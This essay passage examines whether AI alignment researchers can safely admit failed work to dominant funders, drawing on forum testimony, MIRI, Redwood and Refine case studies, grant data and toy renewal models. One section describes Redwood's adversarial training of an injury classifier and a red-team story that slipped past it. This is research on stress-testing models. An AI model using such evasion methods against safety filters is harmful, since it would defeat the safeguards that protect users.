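### What could an outsider check?

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published soon after the original essay, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for an outside study of how often the approach succeeds. The older summary pages would help with such a study because they describe each grant's purpose. Linking grants to results would be harder because Coefficient Giving lets researchers leave its name out of their papers.

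An outsider could check some of the funders' statements but would need private records for others.

| Statement | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving funds projects that will probably fail | Partly. The grants are public, but the staff's estimates of their chances generally are not. |
| It accepts that reasonable bets fail | Partly. An outsider could look for further grants to teams that published a failure, but not to teams that admitted one privately. |
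| It publishes the vast majority of its grants | Partly, by comparing its databases with what grantees disclose. |
| Its staff forecast results and track the forecasts | No, unless it publishes them. |
| Check-ins cover the problems grantees have met | Only by asking grantees, who may not want to answer. |
| Written compliance reports don't affect renewal | No. |
| Farm animal groups that lose renewable funding often get an exit grant | Partly. A short final grant might be one, but the outsider would also need a list of refusals. |
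| The Long-Term Future Fund approves applications above a set average score | No, because the scores are private. |

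## What do people in the field say they hold back?

Some people in AI safety have said that they or their colleagues are afraid of a funder, mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and much of AI safety's money and staff came from it.) Grants databases and policy statements don't show whether researchers have this fear, and much of the testimony is hearsay or anonymous. Almost all of it is about criticizing other people.

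### A warning about a critical paper

In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that the study of existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. They later wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some early readers had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticizing central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The two added that they didn't know whether these fears were justified.

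Cremer and Kemp gave their names and heard the warnings themselves, so their account is good evidence that some senior people were afraid. It is much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy would have punished anyone. They also protected the scholars' identities, so nobody else can ask what the fear was based on.

The most detailed reply came from a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who disclosed that they were about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. One of the two authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants. The former employee found it inconceivable that a single paper would end those grants. The other author's institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no funding to cut. The former employee had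 also searched at length for a proven case of retaliation and found none. One critic of the movement claimed to have gathered reports of censorship for months, but the main example was a Facebook post that a moderator had deleted in 2013.

This argument is fair for institutes but less reassuring for a junior researcher, because she can't infer from a grant to her institute that her own next application is safe or that her supervisor will want to keep working with her.

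Cremer conceded that nobody had given her convincing evidence that Open Philanthropy punished critics, and that her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. But the people who feared punishment had influence over the money and jobs of more junior researchers, and they had acted on their fear. Open Philanthropy might behave well, she wrote, while researchers lower in the funding hierarchy did harm by assuming that it wouldn't. The same problem arises in the earlier model when a team underestimates its chance of renewal after admitting a failure, and one anxious supervisor can pass that mistaken estimate on to everybody they advise.

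### Fear at second hand

RobertM (2023), in *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, described the same fear after working on LessWrong in Berkeley for half a year. He kept hearing that people were reluctant to voice criticism, usually because they feared annoying an important funder. He based the post on personal experience, not a "rigorous survey," and gave no names or numbers. His account is hearsay, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he thought people overestimated the danger of speaking up.

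RobertM argued that critics should speak even if funders might really punish them for it. If a funder punishes an accurate critic, other people can react only if they have seen both the criticism and the refusal to fund. He expected a few such cases to reveal a pattern, because obviously good projects tend to attract several funders. That seems optimistic for alignment research. Funders turn down most applications, usually in private and for many reasons, so a punished critic would look much like any other unsuccessful applicant.

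He acknowledged that courage was easy for him because he was an experienced software engineer and could return to industry if every funder and employer in the field turned against him. In the terms of the earlier model, he had a good outside option, though it was outside alignment. A researcher living on a first grant may have no such option.

One person who replied to his post had attributed other people's fears to social anxiety until a central organization in the movement rejected the commenter's job application. The organization said the commenter did not believe strongly enough in longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. The commenter had published a critique of that view. The commenter did not resent the decision and appreciated the explanation, but concluded that the fears were more justified than they had seemed. An employer can reasonably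 want staff who accept its mission, and this one might have discovered the disagreement in an interview anyway. Still, this is the clearest case here of someone losing an opportunity over a stated opinion, although it involved a job rather than a grant.

People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* points out that a useful critique has to get through many steps before it changes a decision, partly because decision makers think differently than their critics expect. A researcher might therefore decide that a criticism is pointless and drop it. A commenter there said instead that AI safety researchers ignored or discouraged dissent because they thought they had little time, whereas global health groups sought outside audits.

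Another group of anonymous critics objected to demands for examples of suppressed work. They argued that if fear stops people from publishing, there will be few examples to point to. That is true, but there would also be few examples if people had little fear, so the shortage supports neither side.

### Critics who would not sign

In 2023 two people using the name Omega began publishing long, anonymous evaluations of large alignment organizations. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a nontechnical member of the effective altruism community. They started with the nonprofit Redwood Research. *Critiques of Redwood Research* lists a lack of senior machine learning staff among their complaints. They then evaluated Conjecture, a London startup, in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*.

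The anonymous writers explained that signing their work would "not be a wise move, professionally speaking." This is first-hand testimony from people who acted on their fear, but they didn't say whom they feared. It could have been a funder, a future employer or their own colleagues. Fear of offending Open Philanthropy doesn't easily explain their anonymity in the case of Conjecture, which had received $10 million from venture capitalists.

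The two critics' anonymity made their claims harder to assess. They often couldn't say that they had seen something themselves without risking exposure. One reader had no way to judge their claim that Conjecture had damaged the cause of AI safety among British policymakers, because the critics, their sources and the policymakers were all unnamed. *Against anonymous hit pieces* objected that people have a right to face their accuser, and that anonymous calls for a group to stop hiring and raising money are open to abuse. The critics warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Readers had good reason to ask whether the critics were competing for the same grants as the groups they criticized, though in a field this small the answer might have identified them.

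*Omega's Shortform*, written by the nontechnical author under the name Omega, describes the reaction to the Conjecture critique as painful. The critique had taken many weekends to write, and some commenters seemed to suspect deliberate deception. The author thought commenters might have phrased things differently to a named person. Anonymity may have both protected the author's career and made the reception harsher. Some readers were kind, including one who disagreed strongly with both critiques but offered to help with the next.

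Omega, a pair of critics, came closer than most of these writers to discussing failed research. They said they would welcome rigorous negative results, which could save other researchers from dead ends, and that they expected even very capable researchers to fail in ways that taught the field something. But they also thought that $10 million, enough by their estimate for 33 person-years of work, should produce at least one success, and that having none should count significantly against an organization. Both positions are reasonable, but a team that took them seriously would still worry about publishing repeated failures, even though Omega had no grants to give.

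Another forum user noticed how few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy appeared on the forum and started a thread to collect them. The user complained that alignment money went to San Francisco Bay Area groups whose leaders had close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff. Someone replied that the user's list of organizations was only a selection, and described a social scene in Berkeley in which grantmakers and researchers worked in the same offices, went to the same parties and sometimes dated. The complaint is about how the funder selects grantees, and it's hard to guess how such closeness affects candor, since people differ in whether they find it easier or much harder to admit a failure to a friend.

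### The 2024 withdrawal

In June 2024, Berger (2024) announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new ones. Good Ventures said it wanted to focus on fewer strategies, ones that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with. Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

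The announcement didn't list everything Good Ventures was dropping. It mentioned that Good Ventures would not start funding research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Readers inferred other exclusions, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had become open to work on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work.

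None of these areas is alignment research, but the withdrawal started an argument about what grantees could safely say. Moskovitz joined in and said that a controversial grant used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress. He disliked hearing people reduce this to a fear of bad publicity. He also no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He is entitled to that position, and many donors would share it, but a grantee who reads it may start to worry about whom to invite to a conference.

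Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong and one of the groups affected. He argued that the damage went far beyond 5 percent of the budget. He said an organization that worked on an excluded subject could lose support for everything else it did, and that several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed to him that the arrangement resembled a blacklist. In his account, Open Philanthropy couldn't state the limits clearly because doing so might embarrass its donor. Grantees therefore had to guess, and cautious people would stay well inside the real limits. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast episode that its hosts call one-sided, he added that a grant had to be obviously low in reputational risk because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

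Moskovitz accepted some of this. He said he couldn't judge every case himself and had needed to draw the line broadly. He also wrote that, going by Habryka's impression, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions," which he had not intended and would try to reduce. This is the nearest thing to an admission from the funder's side, but it concerned how people who worked at Open Philanthropy felt, and Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's account of them.

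Habryka's best guess was that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could well affect whether a grant went through, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy mattered much less. He gave no example of a grantee who had lost money this way. His own group's case is weak evidence, because Good Ventures had several other reasons to stop supporting it. He plainly had a grievance, but he also knew many people in the field, so his hearsay deserves more weight than most.

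Moskovitz also held back when readers asked him to explain particular decisions. He declined because every added detail gave people more to attack, and said he would "choose to be less legible instead." He is the only named person in these disputes to say outright that he would tell people less because of how they react. His reticence makes things worse for grantees, who have to estimate the risk of speaking from whatever he is willing to explain.

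### Hundreds of grantees who disagree

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grants and posts as lukeprog, answered some of the complaints in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about the basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk at all. He also wrote that a refusal did not show why Open Philanthropy had made it, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong.

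The figure of "hundreds" is good evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't require its grantees to share its opinions on AI, but weak evidence about whether they were afraid to disagree, because it doesn't show whether outspoken grantees were refused more often than quiet ones. Suppose a funder renews 80 percent of its quiet grantees and 60 percent of its outspoken ones. If 500 outspoken grantees apply, it will renew 300 of them and can truthfully say that it funds hundreds of people who disagree with it, even though speaking out doubled their chance of refusal from 20 to 40 percent. The figure also leaves out anyone who disagreed and kept quiet.

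The risk also depends on the kind of disagreement. A researcher who doubts that AI is dangerous contradicts the funder's worldview without accusing anyone. It is riskier to write that a particular grantmaker has poor judgment, or that the donor's politics are distorting the field. Muehlhauser did not count the grantees who had made such criticisms. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics but said he had doubts about Good Ventures. Settling the question would require the funder's records, to compare how often it renewed grants to public critics and to similar grantees who had said nothing.

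The two men also disagreed about how much other donors could help. Muehlhauser reported that his colleagues had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the previous year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had dropped. But he acknowledged that those donors turned down most of the recommendations. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still provided about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, and specifically untrue of his own team. Other donors could offer only limited reassurance to an alignment researcher worried about offending Good Ventures.

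### Criticizing AI companies, and evaluating them

Muehlhauser also wrote that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, and that he thought this happened too rarely. He later posted examples that a colleague had collected. Two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, were removed from the list after a reader asked about them, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. The remaining examples show that a grantee can criticize these companies in public, but they can't be used to estimate how many others want to and don't dare, because the colleague gathered convenient cases.

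There is little testimony on the other side. One forum user had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. Another commenter claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to restrain several efforts to explain AI risk bluntly to policymakers, and guessed that it considered the messengers too inexperienced. The same commenter thought this had become less severe over time. Habryka believed that by late 2024 grantees could safely criticize OpenAI, but that criticizing Anthropic was slightly risky.

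Researchers who evaluate AI companies for a living have more reason to worry about offending them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The forum had published an open letter about "embedded evaluators," outsiders who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and asked companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent." Bak-Coleman doubts that many of the forum's members meet that standard. He traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among all three. One evaluator's chief executive had previously worked at OpenAI, at a university center supported by the same donors, and at the philanthropic adviser Longview.

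His test, borrowed from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He then asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the inspections.

The comparison with industry funding is stronger here than for ordinary alignment grants, because a donor with shares in an AI company might gain a lot from a mild report on that company's model. However, Bak-Coleman writes about structure and public perception, and he doesn't identify any report that an evaluator softened. He anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs, and he answers that individual intentions are irrelevant. That may be right for public trust, but judging whether the reports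 are accurate also requires looking at precautions. According to Habryka, METR had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest.

### Who talks about failed research?

The table grades the main accounts by how the speakers know what they describe.

| Account | Basis | Named? | What people might hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp on the warnings they received | First-hand about the warnings, hearsay about the funder | They are, but the people who warned them are not | Criticism of leading figures, for fear of funders |
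| RobertM on people in Berkeley | Mostly hearsay | Forum name | Criticism of the funder |
| Omega on signing critiques | First-hand | No | Criticism of other research groups |
| Habryka on the 2024 withdrawal | Partly first-hand, partly hearsay from staff | Yes | Criticism of the funder, and work on unwelcome subjects |
| Moskovitz on explaining his grants | First-hand | Yes | The donor's own reasons |
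| Forum user on Open Philanthropy and Anthropic | Hearsay | Forum name | Campaigning that might harm an AI company |
| Bak-Coleman on evaluators | Inference from public records | Yes | Nothing specific |

None of this testimony is about admitting failed research. Nobody in these disputes mentions leaving a failed alignment project out of a grantee report, knowing a colleague who did, or being asked to by a funder. The fear that people do describe may not extend to reporting failures, because a funder has much more use for learning that a method failed than for an attack on its donor.

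The silence could mean that such concealment is rare, but anyone who described it would have to reveal the failure they had wanted to hide and admit to misleading a funder. Anonymity would protect them less than it protected Omega, because many people could have written a critique of Conjecture, whereas only a few would know that a certain experiment had failed in a certain month. Hiding a failure is also less likely to cause a public quarrel, since it has no obvious victim to complain on a forum.

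A confidential survey could avoid some of these problems by asking researchers separately whether they had dropped a criticism of a funder in the past year and whether they had left a failed result out of a report to one. It would need to include alignment researchers with secure salaries, since otherwise nobody could tell whether people kept quiet from fear of losing a grant or from ordinary embarrassment. Coefficient Giving would be the wrong organization to run it because it funds alignment research.

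## What happened to alignment groups that admitted failed work?

Until somebody runs such a survey, the best evidence of how funders react to failure comes from groups that have publicly admitted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research and the Refine incubator have each published an account of work that fell short. MIRI and Redwood were still operating years later, but only Redwood is known to have received a new grant from its main funder after the admission, and it was unusually close to that funder.

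### MIRI gives up on its main project

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest alignment groups. In 2017 it began looking for a new way to build AI that people could align. It wanted to avoid relying on gradient descent, which trains today's models through many small adjustments. MIRI had a policy of keeping most of this work secret.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed," because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff were leaving, and others wanted to try to rescue the work.

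The post's verdict is plain, but it doesn't explain which ideas MIRI tried or where they failed. Another researcher could learn from it that a well-funded team had given up, but not how to avoid the same mistakes. But MIRI had told the public little about the project's successes either.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), sent nine days later, was milder and mentioned "less concrete progress than we expected." Someone who read only the newsletter might have thought MIRI had had a slow year. But the newsletter pointed readers to the full post, and MIRI's LessWrong summary opened with Soares's own words, so it would be harsh to call this concealment.

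MIRI had little reason to worry about money at the time. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) had announced its largest grant ever, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. This grant and the rest of an earlier one covered roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021. The earlier grant was $2.65 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), so Open Philanthropy had nearly tripled its support. The new grant had another year to run when Soares wrote about the failure. MIRI described its funding situation as good and held no winter fundraiser, preferring to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

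The timing of MIRI's admission fits an honest change of mind at least as well as it fits a decision to wait until the new grant had arrived. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the project but also said the concrete results were disappointing. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) dates its $6.24 million share of the grant to February 2020, and the admission came ten months after that. By then MIRI had seen another year of poor results, which is a good reason to become more pessimistic.

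In May 2021 MIRI announced the largest donation in its history, from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, and a gift of about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The admission therefore didn't drive away every donor. But the gifts don't show how Open Philanthropy reacted, and few alignment groups have longtime supporters with cryptocurrency fortunes. MIRI quoted the admission again in its next strategy update, in 2024, so it doesn't seem to have regretted making it.

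### Redwood corrects its own report

Redwood tried to make a language model reliable enough that it would never continue a story by injuring someone. One model proposed continuations, and a second model, the classifier, blocked any that seemed likely to describe an injury. Contractors used software that suggested wording changes to help them find injuries the classifier would miss, and the team trained the classifier on what they found. In its 2025 call for research, Open Philanthropy later listed this technique, adversarial training, among the field's disappointments.

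In May 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported that the filter had reduced injurious continuations of ordinary text from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent. Adversarial training had also made the classifier more resistant to the kinds of attack it was trained on. Redwood published a blog post about the project around the same time.

Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, posts on LessWrong as dmz. On September 17, four months after the paper, he wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the team had fallen "well short" of its target. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen text nor eliminated the worst failures. After about 40 minutes with the team's own tools, one researcher produced a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned a 0.10 percent probability that the story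 described an injury.

dmz also wrote that the original blog post had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood added a note about this at the top of the old post. Researchers don't often do this. MIRI admitted that its research had failed, but Redwood also admitted that its first report had been misleading, which is a harder thing to say because it gives readers a reason to doubt the next report.

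The team's own mistakes could explain the result, so it didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training doesn't work. It had asked contractors for examples that the classifier would rate as safe, so they mostly supplied borderline cases, and the training data included few truly gruesome ones. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the tools. These details could save another team months of work, and MIRI's admission didn't include any comparable ones.

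According to the theory of dated evidence, people disclose a failure once it is too old to affect anyone's opinion of their present work. MIRI fits this theory fairly well, since it was moving on from the failed work, but Redwood doesn't. When Redwood admitted failure, its team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches and planned to continue with simpler tasks.

### Redwood's funding

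Open Philanthropy gave Redwood four grants totaling $9.42 million in 2021. In August 2022, the month before the admission, it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood, like MIRI, admitted its failure soon after receiving a large grant, when it wouldn't need another for some time.

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood a further $5.3 million for general support in 2023. This is the most useful fact in these histories because it shows that the dominant funder funded a group again after a public admission. The grant was half the size of the previous one, but the drop is weak evidence of a penalty, because the database entry doesn't give the grant's length and some of the earlier money had gone to Constellation, an office Redwood ran for itself and other groups.

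Open Philanthropy also probably learned little from the post. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* list Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as Redwood's treasurer in 2021 and 2022 and as a director until November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, was a director until August 2024. dmz thanked Karnofsky for detailed feedback on a draft of the admission.

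In the earlier model, a group no longer gains by hiding failure once the funder detects more than a third of concealments. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive was on Redwood's board, which probably put the chance of detection well above a third, so Redwood had little to gain by hiding the failure from Open Philanthropy. It still had to decide whether to tell everyone else, and many groups in its position would have kept quiet. If Open Philanthropy already knew in August how badly the project had gone, the $10.7 million grant would be good evidence of tolerance. But nothing public shows what Karnofsky or his colleagues knew by then.

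The two anonymous critics who evaluated Redwood in 2023 quoted its admission of failure against it. They called the failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of unsuccessful work on similar defenses, and thought a better search of the literature could have saved considerable time and money. Their criticism may be right, but it would have been harder to write if Redwood had not published the admission. The post also drew praise from Habryka, who commented that he had been very glad to see it and that, as far as he could tell, Redwood had not made a similar error since.

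Stan reported that by September 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is more than the 2021, 2022 and 2023 grants combined, so the admission didn't ruin Redwood's relationship with its main funder. But the grant is weak evidence that the admission helped or was harmless, because Redwood had been doing other research for years and the funder was presumably paying for that.

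### A score of zero out of five

Refine was much smaller. The London startup Conjecture ran it in 2022 as a three-month paid fellowship for people who wanted to develop their own approaches to alignment. It aimed to produce researchers whose ideas differed radically from established ones.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) appeared a few weeks after the first group of five participants finished. Two were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from existing work. One was still developing an approach, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one needed more training. Refine's leader, Adam Shimi, scored this as zero out of five and wrote that the pilot had failed by its original measure.

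He could easily have written a favorable report using only true statements. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the program. He mentions both facts only after the score.

Shimi blamed his own choices for much of the result. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and their friends, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought the program had spent too little time testing participants' ideas for weaknesses. By the end he doubted that the original goal had been right, since training new people to find a solution delayed the work of finding it.

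The Refine post is the fullest of the three admissions and probably the least risky. Conjecture had no plans for a second group, and Shimi wanted to return to his own research there. In the earlier model, the value of renewal, V, was close to zero, so admitting the failure risked almost nothing. The post even helped him explain why he was stopping. Conjecture's main known backers were venture capitalists, so Refine is also weak evidence about grantees of a dominant philanthropic funder.

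### Researchers with an employer

Alignment researchers at AI companies don't apply for grants, but they have published disappointing results too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a neural network. The team had tested whether the tool helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, and found that a much simpler method worked better, especially on kinds of requests that weren't in the detectors' training data. The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it had released a large collection of them for other researchers the year before.

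On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that explaining a neural network's mechanisms completely has proven difficult, and his team is shifting from that goal to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. His wording is milder than "largely failed," and fairly so, because the team has made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models.

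A company can move researchers from a failed project to another one without anyone losing a salary, and it benefits from learning early that a method doesn't work. Experienced researchers at these companies could also find other jobs quickly. So it isn't surprising that they can admit this kind of failure. But neither admission threatened a product. In the surveys of government and industry scientists, employees reported much more suppression than academics did, which is a reason to expect less candor when a failed experiment reflects badly on something the company sells.

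### The five cases together

| Project | What the authors admitted | When | Who was paying | Funding afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 research program | It had "largely failed," with few details | Almost four years after it began | Open Philanthropy, roughly 60 percent of the budget | Existing grant ran through 2021; large cryptocurrency gifts in May 2021 |
| Redwood's injury classifier | It fell well short, and the first report was too positive | Four months after the first report | Open Philanthropy, with a new $10.7 million grant | $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023; $36 million from Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 |
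| Refine | Zero of five participants met the target | A few weeks after the program ended | Conjecture | Conjecture planned no second group |
| Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simpler method | In the report of the results | Google | The team turned to other research |
| Anthropic's attempt to explain networks completely | It has proven difficult | As the team changed its priorities | Anthropic | Too early to know |

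Outsiders could have discovered some of these failures more easily than others. Redwood's paper was public, and a skeptical reader could have attacked the classifier. Nobody outside MIRI could have tested its secret research, so MIRI could probably have dropped the project without announcing it. That makes MIRI's admission the more impressive act of candor, though it taught other researchers less.

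An admission about one project also doesn't show that a group is open about all of them. Redwood's anonymous critics believed it had never written up a significant fraction of its research, and that the unpublished work was generally weaker. They suggested that Redwood had little reason to publish for the benefit of Open Philanthropy, its main funder, which already knew its plans well. If they were right, Open Philanthropy was well informed about Redwood's failures, while other researchers heard about only some of them.

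### Grants that left little trace

The missing cases are harder to study. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what became of grants from two Long-Term Future Fund rounds, at least two years after they were paid. Most came from the round described in the fund's *April 2019* (2019), which had 21 grantees and a budget of $875,150. He skipped five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and looked up the other 23 on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

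| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He couldn't judge about a quarter of the grants, which made up 36 percent of the money, because they had left so little trace. He skipped five other grants, so the share of grants he couldn't have judged across both rounds could be anywhere from 21 to 39 percent. The obscure grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest, but there were only six of them, so one or two big grants could account for the difference.

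Sempere at first assumed that projects he couldn't find had failed, as Milgrom's skeptical buyer would have. When he followed up on some of them, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to understand or hard to find. So his assumption would have been unfair to those grantees, and a quarter is too high an estimate of hidden failures, though public information isn't enough to tell by how much.

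The grantees may not have hidden anything from the fund either. Sempere mentions reviews that grantees sent to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then managed the fund, and suggests that future evaluations could use them. Those reviews might have described the failures he was looking for.

He didn't publish his judgments of most grants because he worried that researchers who had produced nothing might feel bad, that other people might treat them poorly, and that his quick assessments might be wrong. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers. In the two assessments he published, he rated a series of videos about alignment more successful than expected and a community center in Moscow as successful as expected. The six disappointing grants therefore remain publicly unnamed, even though he was an outsider with no funding of his own to protect. A grantmaker or a colleague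 might keep quiet for the same considerate reasons.

The review is old, and commenters told Sempere that the fund had changed a good deal by 2021. Many of the grants also had nothing to do with alignment experiments. His figures are a rough guide to how easily people can lose track of a small grant, but they don't measure the failure rate of alignment research.

Funders' own retrospectives can have the opposite gap. In its fundraising post *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Manifund reviews some early grants from its AI safety program and argues that a few successes are enough to show that a hits-based program is worthwhile. One of these successes is the $143,000 that helped start a research group called Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund's argument is reasonable if the question is whether the program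 was worth its cost, but it doesn't help a researcher learn which ideas have already failed.

### Why continued funding doesn't prove that candor is safe

MIRI and Redwood both had large new grants when they admitted failure. If groups with secure funding are more willing to admit failure, the groups that do so will tend to keep their funding whatever the funder thinks of the admission.

Suppose 100 groups each have a failed project. Forty are secure and have a 90 percent chance of renewal, while the other 60 have a 40 percent chance. Half the secure groups publish an admission, but only a tenth of the others do. Suppose also that the funder ignores admissions.

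| | Groups | Expected renewals | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted failure | 26 | 20.4 | 78 percent |
| Said nothing | 74 | 39.6 | 54 percent |

Candor makes no difference to renewal here, but an observer would see that candid groups did much better and might conclude that funders reward it. Candid groups could do better even if funders punished candor. If every admission lowered a group's chance of renewal by 15 percentage points, the candid groups would still have a renewal rate of 63 percent, well above that of the silent ones.

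The real record contains much less evidence than this example. MIRI's known funding after its admission came from an existing grant and from other donors, and Refine didn't seek a second round. Redwood is the only case in which the dominant funder is known to have paid again. That one renewal doesn't rule out a low renewal rate, since a funder that renewed only 30 percent of candid groups would still have a 30 percent chance of renewing any one of them.

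Groups that closed are the hardest to include. A team that loses its money may have nobody left to write a postmortem, and its members may be applying for jobs with people who would read it. If a team admitted a failure privately, lost its grant and closed, the public would see neither the admission nor the funder's refusal to renew. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. If only a fifth fall short, that one year will have produced more than 40 failures, and MIRI and Redwood may be a poor guide to what happens to those teams.

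### Why a lost grant doesn't prove punishment

A group that admits a failure can also lose funding for unrelated reasons. Redwood never received $6.6 million promised by the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, because FTX collapsed about two months after Redwood's admission. Someone who saw only the dates might wrongly conclude that a donor had backed out because of the post.

Redwood's later accounts could mislead in the same way. ProPublica shows contributions falling from $9.4 million in 2023 to $9,659 in 2024. The filings don't explain the drop, but Redwood spent only $2.9 million in 2024 and ended the year with $6.5 million in net assets, so it may not have needed a grant that year. MIRI's spending also fell after its admission, from a high of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that uses AI to check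 its claims. But MIRI had chosen to scale back the failed research, and its 2020 spending included the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

Even when a funder refuses a group because of a failed project, it may be reacting to the failure rather than the admission. A funder that learns an approach doesn't work should often stop paying for it, and would do so even if it had learned this from someone else. In the earlier model, 40 of every 100 teams that admit a failure lose their renewal, but 20 would have lost it even if they had successfully hidden the failure. Candor therefore caused at most half of the refusals in that example, and a team couldn't tell from its refusal letter whether candor had caused its own.

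A group's members may also fare differently from the group. ProPublica lists four technical staff who left Redwood during 2023, including Ziegler, without giving reasons. They may have left for better jobs, or because Redwood was changing direction. In either case, Redwood would look like a success for candor in a grants database, but a junior researcher deciding whether to sign a postmortem would probably care more about what happened to the people who signed the last one.

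## What makes researchers report failures more fully?

The best evidence on how to get researchers to report failures comes from rules that commit them to a question, and sometimes commit a journal to publishing the paper, before anyone knows the result. There is also good evidence that researchers become bolder when funders forgive failure, but they may not become more candid about it. Most of the changes that alignment funders could make to their grants are untested.

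### Tolerance for failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) imagines an agent who works for two periods and can either use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to work at first. If it works, the agent learns that it is better than the familiar one and can use it again.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 70 percent. By Manso's formula, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least about 42 percent. At 45 percent, an agent who tries the new method first, and goes back to the familiar one after a failure, can expect 1.04 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 from using the familiar method twice.

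An employer who fires people after an early failure may discourage them from trying new methods, which fail more often at first. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Under this contract, someone who fails twice can earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails, because early success suggests that the person stuck to a familiar method. Without the reward for later success, people could do nothing and call it a failed experiment.

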